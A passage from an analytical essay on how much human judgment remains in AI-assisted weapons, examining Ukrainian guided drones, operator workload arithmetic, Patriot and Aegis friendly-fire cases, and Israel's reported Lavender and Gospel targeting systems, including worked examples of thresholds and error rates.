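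The best public check on the makers' claims is a 2026 Ukrainian government trial, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) ("The drone itself finds and destroys the target"). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

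This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A module that hits with probability p on each attempt passes with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.9 if p is 0.8 and still 0.5 if p is 0.5. If all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass only about one time in sixteen, so at least some of them are probably better than that, but the trial doesn't show how much better. Brave1, the state defence-technology programme that helped run the trial, was independent of the makers, but it had an interest in the result because it wants to spread this technology as widely as possible.

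Soldiers' accounts are more mixed. Technicians who work with these drones told the New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A pilot called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the targeting system his unit tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. These accounts and the higher figures could both be right if the modules help most where jamming would otherwise bring the drone down. On a clear link, a good pilot may do better than the module. VGI-9, for example, can reliably reach a tank but can't guarantee a hit on its weakest armour.

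Some of the complaints may also be out of date. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, about one for every 90 of the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukrainian companies were making a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Axe (2026) reported in July 2026, in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, that AI guidance had spread from short-range drones to fixed-wing ones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Russia uses the same approach. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes a Russian drone called Tyuvik whose makers say it attacks on its own after an operator has chosen the target.

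None of these rates measures how often the drones hit the right target. Pavlov and Hunder describe a strike by Mex on "what appeared to be a Russian tank". If the tank was a decoy, the strike would still count as a hit.

### One person, several aircraft

The last human act can come earlier still when one person is responsible for several aircraft. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes the "loyal wingman" arrangement, in which a fighter pilot gives tasks to a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam radars, strike or draw enemy fire. Seven countries had at least one such programme in 2023. Two American prototypes, built by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025, but test flights do not measure how often the aircraft would hit their targets in combat.

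What the pilot decides depends on the order. If it is "follow that radar lorry and wait for my word", the pilot's last decision is whether to approve the strike. If it is "destroy any radar that switches on in this valley", the last decision is giving the order, unless the pilot can call the drone back. The pilot is also flying a fighter and perhaps avoiding a missile, so even with a formal right to approve each strike, the pilot may have very little time to decide. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, warns that people who overrate a machine teammate may become complacent about tasks such as finding targets. He adds that more autonomy may demand more from the operator, who has to handle situations the software wasn't trained for.

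Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle:

drones per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A drone's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long the operator has to spend on it before leaving it alone again. If each drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before the first needs attention again, so one operator can handle seven drones. If each drone instead needs a 60-second strike decision, the operator can handle only three.

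Most operators would face a mixture of short and long visits. If one visit in six requires a 60-second strike decision and the rest take 20 seconds, the average is about 27 seconds and the formula gives 5.5 drones, or five in practice. Even five is generous, because the formula leaves the operator no spare time and assumes the drones need attention one after another. If two drones find targets at once, the second has to wait a minute, and its target may have gone by then.

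We can also test a claim by solving the formula for the time an operator has for each drone. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one operator manage dozens of drones, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. With 24 drones and a neglect time of 120 seconds, the operator has about five seconds for each. To spend a full minute on each, the operator would need drones that can operate unattended for 23 minutes. That may be realistic for drones that are only flying to an area or waiting on the ground, but the operator couldn't decide carefully about 24 attacks that all arise within a few minutes.

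*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) lists relief from mental overload among the reasons armed forces want more autonomy. In the formula, better software lengthens the neglect time, which is how long a drone can work without the operator's attention. The operator could spend the time gained on each decision. But if the commander assigns more drones instead, the operator is as busy as before and responsible for more attacks.

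### What would a person have noticed?

Soldiers have strong reasons to let a machine finish an attack. Mex said his strike, at 20 kilometres, would have been impossible without the guidance system. Drones that need less steering also let crews work from farther back, which matters because Russian units hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. New operators can learn the automated functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS, whereas flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice.

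Soldiers who delegate the steering may also give up less judgment than it seems. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies about 55 to 85 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers by hand in the final approach is reacting to a scene that has already changed. The software on board doesn't have this delay, so it can follow a swerving lorry better, but it can't identify the driver as a civilian.

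Jamming doesn't always force this choice. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, so its pilot can keep watching and turn it away at any point before it hits. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had scaled up this simpler solution and that it had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. Axe's report suggests that AI guidance has since become as useful, at least at ranges where a cable is impractical.

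The objections to delegation mostly concern the choice of target. The officer who saw pilots outperform the software was talking about spotting tanks in a field, a problem of perception that better training data may fix. He thought it was only a matter of time before the software caught up. More footage seems less likely to help software judge what a person intends. In his essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea but argues that close combat among civilians requires judgment that software can't supply.

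His examples of that judgment are hypothetical, though, and in the event he describes from experience, it failed. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his patrol. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

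Ramos had the power to refuse, and his decision determined the outcome, but he had no information that contradicted the rest. Three sources agreed, but their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because people who have all heard that the enemy is close may interpret the same movement in the same way. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, and he would still have left the decision to the platoon leader.

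## Can a human supervise a weapon that acts in seconds?

Ramos could ask his snipers and his machine-gun team what they had seen, but crews who defend against incoming missiles may have a minute or less to respond. Since the 1980s, they have used computers to track and classify what the radar detects. No other kind of fighting has a longer record of people supervising fast machines, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes.

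The American Patriot system, which 18 countries operate according to CSIS's *Patriot*, is among the best documented weapons that act in seconds. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its computer classifies an object by how it flies and by whether it answers an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF), then shows the result as an icon on the operator's screen. The operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode can only stop the system from firing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

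### A bomber with a missile's symbol

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado instantly.

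The symbol was wrong because the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad. It was based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit it. The Royal Air Force inquiry thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

An IFF reply would have prevented the shot, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider view of which aircraft were flying. The encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises,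 according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, so the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of a missile than the crew probably took it to be.

The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because its investigators had the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley gives his only in passing. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

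American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could have saved the aircraft by refusing to fire, but they had no information from outside the system that could have given them a reason to refuse.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries left the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

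On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher ready fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. In semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had to approve the shot. With the computer in automatic mode, the commanders' safeguard meant that ordering the launchers to ready had the effect of ordering them to fire.

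US Central Command, however, found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the track was false and came from radar interference, and that the interceptor's seeker found the jet while searching for a missile that wasn't there. But in his 2007 paper, he agreed with Central Command that the system misclassified the aircraft.

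The accounts also differ on whether anyone meant to fire. In the official version, people compared several reports, but the second report added little evidence if the same interference or classification rules had misled both batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

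### When a rare error is common enough

A computer can be right about almost every aircraft and still raise many false alarms if nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,000 flights but 18 per cent of its 11 engagements.

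Suppose the computer recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Over the war, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would be false. If half the flights had been enemy missiles, almost every alarm would have been true, even with the same error rate for friendly aircraft.

To decide how far to trust the computer, a crew therefore has to know what is likely to be flying as well as how accurate the computer is. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust them, would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or killed anyone in the coalition.

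### The minute after the alarm

After the war, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to do this reliably. Staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and each uneventful day makes checking seem less necessary.

When the alarm comes, a monitor also has to work out which aircraft are expected and which tracks look odd, which an operator who has been directing the battle would already know. Research that Hawley reviews shows that people who are monitoring notice problems later and take longer to act. If it takes 40 seconds to understand the screen, a crew with one minute has 20 seconds left to decide.

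Skills also fade over months and years. Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley says the Army also cut training and staffed crews with less experienced people after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

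The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers can't automate. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than before but has had less practice. Bainbridge also saw that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more facts faster than a person, the person can't check that decision in real time. The person can only judge whether it looks plausible, as a report of an incoming missile did in a war against Iraq.

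Hawley reports that Patriot's designers paid little explicit attention to which tasks automation would leave to operators or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer could misclassify aircraft, but crew training didn't cover this.

Hawley warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, before the accidents, so they were not identified only in hindsight. Similar errors also occurred in later tests of new Patriot software. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, though we can't tell from two accidents how much each cause contributed. A well-rested, expert crew might also have fired at the Tornado if it had seen the same symbol and had the same poor link to headquarters.

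### What Aegis showed the crew of the *Vincennes*

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had just fought Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Captain Will Rogers believed the airliner was an attacking F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

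The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the Navy's computerised radar and weapons system. The evidence supports press reports from the time, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says*, which said that Aegis had "properly identified the speed and altitude" of the airliner. Later accounts sometimes make a similar but broader claim, which the evidence does not support, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft itself.

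Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He found that the aircraft was climbing at about 10,000 feet, was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour and had stayed inside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. According to Snopes, every console showed a Mode III transponder signal, which both civilian and military aircraft use. None showed the military Mode II signal that members of the ship's crew remembered seeing.

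Aegis showed correct measurements that fitted an airliner but didn't prove the aircraft was one, so people had to decide what it was. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, said that even without the mistaken report of a military signal, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

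The crew told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Fogarty attributed the misreadings to the stress of the crew's first battle. The display probably contributed too. The Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* explains that speed and altitude weren't on the main Aegis screen, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller one.

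A mix-up over track numbers may also have contributed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that Rogers asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was correct, but track 4474 was by then another aircraft, and the airliner was track 4131. That speed is about 518 miles an hour, close to the 520 that Crowe first gave the public for the airliner. The match suggests that data from the wrong aircraft got into the Navy's early account, but it can't explain why the crew remembered a military signal.

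The report of a descent seems to have confirmed what the crew already believed, and was not the main reason for the attack. Crowe said it came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, when Rogers already had permission to fire.

The nearby frigate USS *Sides* had a simpler radar picture. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing steadily with no sign of a fighter's radar, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his own and that they were reading it right.

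Having accurate altitude and speed readings does not mean the computer should have made the decision. Someone still has to write a rule for which readings justify firing, and the Tornado was shot down because its flight satisfied such a rule.

### What the Army and the Navy taught their crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the Army's doctrine and training for the Patriot air defence system leaned towards trusting the automation, while the Navy's approach to Aegis, its counterpart at sea, leaned towards human judgment. An organisation can therefore encourage or reduce automation bias through its doctrine, training and certification, although people under stress can still make serious mistakes.

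Hawley's account of Patriot supports the claim about the Army. He says the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. After 2003, the Army tested a new command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it had begun to doubt that two people in a van could make these decisions well.

However, the *Vincennes* had a combat information centre, and Rogers received the false reports there. More people can bring in more information but can also pass on one another's mistakes. A handful of accidents isn't enough to determine which service's approach is safer overall, especially since the ships and the batteries faced different threats.

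### Can people decide in advance?

If people can't judge every shot, they could still control a weapon by setting narrow limits in advance, as the officer did by switching one on for ten minutes against a single type of attack boat.

This argument is good when the limits separate threats from everything else. A ballistic missile flies very differently from an airliner, and at sea a crew may know that no civilian ships or friendly aircraft are nearby. A mistaken shot there may waste little more than the interceptor, while failing to fire could lose the ship. If stopping a missile is worth 19 times the harm of a mistaken shot, the same calculation as for the lorry says to fire whenever the probability of a real missile is above 5 per cent, and a person could set that threshold hours before the attack.

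Insisting on human approval can also leave people undefended. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says getting permission often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley supports a high level of automation against large salvos, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

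The American policy group ARI proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which makes sense for a ship under missile attack. But a five-second minimum would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, because they already had about a minute, according to the British inquiry. They needed another source of information to check whether the symbol on their screen was really a missile.

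Limits can fail when people carry them into a new setting. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. The definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad for Iraq, and the planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures didn't account for where the Patriot batteries were. The limits allowed the shot even though the Patriot crew and the Tornado's airmen had all followed their procedures.

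The people who set the limits therefore need much of the same knowledge and control as an officer approving a single strike. They have to know what is likely to enter the area and what could meet the weapon's criteria by accident, and they must be able to change those criteria. Someone also has to notice when the assumptions stop being true, such as when returning bombers start crossing a battery's field of fire. People can do this better than they can judge a missile track in seconds, because they may have hours and can check flight plans, which the weapon's sensors don't provide.

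This kind of control is harder to achieve with weapons that learn what a target looks like. ARI points out that older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, unlike machine-learning systems, follow explicit rules that engineers can trace. Someone who writes a rule about speed and descent can work out which friendly aircraft might satisfy it. Listing every farm vehicle that a trained detector might mistake for a rocket launcher is much harder, and the lorry at the barn was in a district where people use farm vehicles every day.

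## How does software shape a targeting decision before a person sees it?

Requiring an officer to approve each strike only partly makes up for a detector whose mistakes nobody can list in advance. Before she sees a target, other people have chosen which examples the software learned from, how high a score must be before it shows her a name, and what information appears with that name. These choices can largely determine the outcome. The best-known case is Israel's war in Gaza, where journalists have described three targeting systems in detail, though the Israeli military disputes much of their reporting.

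The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to attack. Lavender reportedly scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy? reportedly tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when they come home. Most of what the public knows about Lavender and Where's Daddy? comes from an investigation by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of that investigation. The officers are the source of three often-repeated claims: that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

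### Which examples did the software learn from?

The officers said engineers gave Lavender information about known members of the two groups. The software then identified characteristics that set those members apart, looked for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had proposed a similar machine in a book published under a pen name. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name, but its examples of incriminating characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

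Somebody has to decide who counts as a known member in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the data. Software that learns from such examples will associate a rescue worker's pattern of calls with militancy, and will raise the scores of other rescue workers and of civilians who phone the same sort of people. An officer who later sees a high score can't tell which examples produced it.

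A characteristic can also stop distinguishing militants from other people after the software is trained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in peacetime 40 per cent of militants and 2 per cent of other people change phones within three months. A new phone is then 20 times as common among militants, so it should raise a person's score. If war drives families from their homes and 40 per cent of everyone changes phones, a new phone is no longer evidence that someone is a militant. Software that still uses the peacetime pattern will raise the scores of displaced people who change phones. One of the officers said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. Nobody has said publicly whether Lavender's engineers corrected for this.

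### Where to draw the line

Someone must choose a threshold before a person's score puts them on a list. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, whom the journalists call Colonel Yoav, described this step for a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and decided the threshold for attack, and that humans made the decisions.

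An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of a city's 100,000 people are fighters. With a loose threshold, the software catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so only 48 per cent of the people flagged are fighters. Yet the software has classified about 98 per cent of the city correctly, and a company could truthfully advertise that figure. As with the Patriot's false alarms, a small error rate produces many errors when almost everyone is harmless.

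If a reviewer then rejects half the civilians on the list and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the fighters, the share of fighters on the list rises to 64 per cent. A stricter threshold that catches 70 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of civilians raises it to 83 per cent without a reviewer.

| Invented example | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of the list that is right | Fighters left off |
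|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, no reviewer | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% | 200 |
| Loose threshold, with reviewer | 1,710 | 980 | 64% | 290 |
| Strict threshold, no reviewer | 1,400 | 294 | 83% | 600 |
| Strict threshold, with reviewer | 1,330 | 147 | 90% | 670 |

The person who sets the threshold may therefore decide more than the person who approves the names. To match the strict threshold with the loose list, the reviewer would have to spot about 82 per cent of the mistakes instead of half, while reading more than twice as many names.

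The strict setting leaves 600 fighters off the list, compared with 200 under the loose setting. If the extra 400 go on to fire rockets or ambush patrols, people will die who might have lived under the loose setting, so a commander could reasonably want them on the list. But loosening the threshold also adds 1,666 civilians, about four for each extra fighter. Someone who looks only at the figure for the whole list, where 48 per cent of the names are fighters, won't see that the share among the added names is just 19 per cent.

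A senior officer whom the journalists call B. said that on days when too few people had scores high enough to authorise a strike, his unit lowered the threshold for attacks in Gaza because superiors were shouting for more targets. He also said that the software's list of potential targets grew and shrank with the definition of a Hamas operative, peaking at 37,000 people. The officers didn't say how many of them the army attacked.

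+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation of the Gospel, gives Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza as about 30,000. At its peak, Lavender's list had about 7,000 more names than that. Even if Lavender had found every Hamas member, those extra names, 19 per cent of the list, would have had to be Islamic Jihad members or mistakes. Without a count of Islamic Jihad's members, we can't tell how many were mistakes.

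### What does 10 per cent error mean?

The figure comes from a check that intelligence staff reportedly made about two weeks into the war. They examined by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it was right in about 90 per cent of cases. This is the "share of the list that is right" in the table, so it's a much better result than 90 per cent accuracy across the whole population. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong.

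The accuracy figure may not have held. With a sample of 300, chance would usually move the result by only three or four percentage points either way, but two other problems could matter more. The staff checked whether people had an affiliation with Hamas, and depending on how loosely they used that term, they might have counted a civil defence worker. The result also applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample. If officers later lowered it, the names this added were probably wrong more often than those in the sample. The officers mentioned no second check, and the figure doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

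### What did the officer have in front of them?

The officers said that after the sample, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, since neither group has women in its armed wing. An officer could check this by listening to the target's voice. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval," and that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and handled dozens a day.

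A voice check would leave every wrongly flagged man on the list, so it would do as well as the reviewer in the invented example only if half the civilians on the list were women. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were wrongly flagged men, because a Hamas member had given his phone to another man, such as a son or older brother.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain such a short check. Checking fifty targets for 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes, and an officer with no other duties could spend ten minutes on each in a long shift. B. surely had other duties, but another officer defended the practice on different grounds. He said that a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time and a junior militant wasn't, so the army had to accept the software's margin of error. If that was the reasoning, somebody had decided in advance how much judgment a junior suspect's case deserved.

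Some software output is easier to check than a score assigned to a person. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation, soldiers could use image recognition to find tiny changes in years of satellite pictures that suggested Hamas had buried a rocket launcher in farmland. The software did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst can compare the old and new pictures to judge whether the ground has changed, but has nothing comparable to look at when software gives a man a score of 83 for his resemblance to militants.

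The Gospel's users described working from a checklist. A source from the Targets Administrative Division, which the army created in 2019, told +972 Magazine and Local Call that staff had no time to study targets in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said the division's machine generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas in the past the army had sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza. A former intelligence officer said that a person reviews each target before an attack but need not spend long on it.

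Another system, Where's Daddy?, affected when a target came up for attack. It alerted the targeting officer when a marked man seemed to have entered his family's home. If it had alerted the officer when the man reached a weapons store instead, the officer would have faced a different decision about him. The officers said the army preferred homes partly because its surveillance could easily link each person to a house. They also said that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked in real time.

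People could make large decisions at this stage without anyone calling them approvals. One source in the AI Incident Database text said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. In retrospect, the decision seemed serious to him, and he noted that senior officers didn't make such decisions.

The officer's screen may also show an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a tool that estimates how many people have left an area from the phones connecting to nearby masts. Suppose ten people live in a building and four of their phones normally connect. If a power cut leaves only one phone charged, the software will estimate that two or three people remain when all ten are still inside. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the war had badly damaged Gaza's phone network. Human Rights Watch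 warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area was nearly empty. Facial recognition can also mistake a civilian for a known militant. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points out that poor light, movement and bad angles make this more likely, and that the false match may then feed into a targeting system.

### Rules from above

Some of the most important choices had little to do with software. According to the officers, before the war the army allowed itself to kill only senior commanders at home with civilians around them. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it allowed this for every member of Hamas's armed wing. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped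 run the air campaign against Islamic State, has said that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero civilian deaths, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

B. said that after about a week, the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 to five, which made attacks very difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it. He said it later rose again. If B. is right, whoever set the limit changed which houses the army bombed, while the officers who checked voices kept doing the same job. The limits could also replace judgment of individual cases. An officer who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine and Local Call that a strike on a house with five expected deaths used to get approval only sometimes. Under a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", his colleagues could strike every target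 on file with five or fewer expected deaths.

Several experts object to blaming the software. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says the technology is a problem but that people decide how to use it. The technology reporter Brian Merchant argues that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. The Israeli army's choice of targets early in the war supports them. Years before, commanders had chosen a category called "power targets", which includes high-rises and public buildings. The army said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were in that category.

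But the policy also depended on the software. B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior members before the war, and the old procedure, in which an officer cross-checked the evidence on each person, could handle a few dozen names. Without Lavender, commanders could still have declared every junior member a target, but they would have had no quick way to produce tens of thousands of names and addresses.

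### What the Israeli military disputes

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and held no list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

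Colonel Yoav's lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial about prediction, because he described software that did roughly that in May 2021. But the lecture doesn't show what officers used in October 2023. The military later told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that its analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets and that they examine those targets independently with high-ranking officers. Both statements could be true if the AI found buildings and the database covered people.

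Others dispute that a target got only 20 seconds of review. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the Gospel and Lavender are only a very preliminary part of the process, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the recommendations in a "target room". The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation also reported that an analyst vetted the recommendations and a senior officer then put those that passed in the army's target bank. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation, according to the NZ Herald, which carried the story.

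The same investigation doesn't show that those steps worked. It found that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether the recommendations got enough scrutiny, The Jerusalem Post reported. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the army also appeared to have relaxed its limits on civilian casualties. He thought this, combined with the systems' speed and doubtful accuracy, had raised the death toll. According to Ynetnews, the military answered that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians, but the military gave no figures that would let anyone check this claim.

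In part, the military is describing what its directives require, while the officers are describing what they did. Practice may also have varied, since RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are thought to differ between sectors and commanders. The 20-second figure comes from B.'s description of his own work and covers one check on junior suspects. B. said a separate examination of civilian harm still had to follow. Later accounts, including some by +972 Magazine itself, made 20 seconds sound like the standard time for approving a strike.

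The officers also disagree about the dates. Some said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. A different officer said that tracking spread to everyone on Lavender's list some weeks later. Even if all of them were honest, nobody outside the army can say how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

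Other basic facts remain unverified. Fortune (2024) could not confirm the account given by the investigation's sources, all of whom were unnamed. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that without privileged access it is hard to establish what part such software played in any particular strike. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* expresses doubt that the Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as the early reports suggested. The army could settle much of this by publishing the thresholds it used, when it changed them and the share of recommendations that analysts rejected. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret, however, because it could mean either that the software was good or that nobody was really checking.

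### When a language model writes the options

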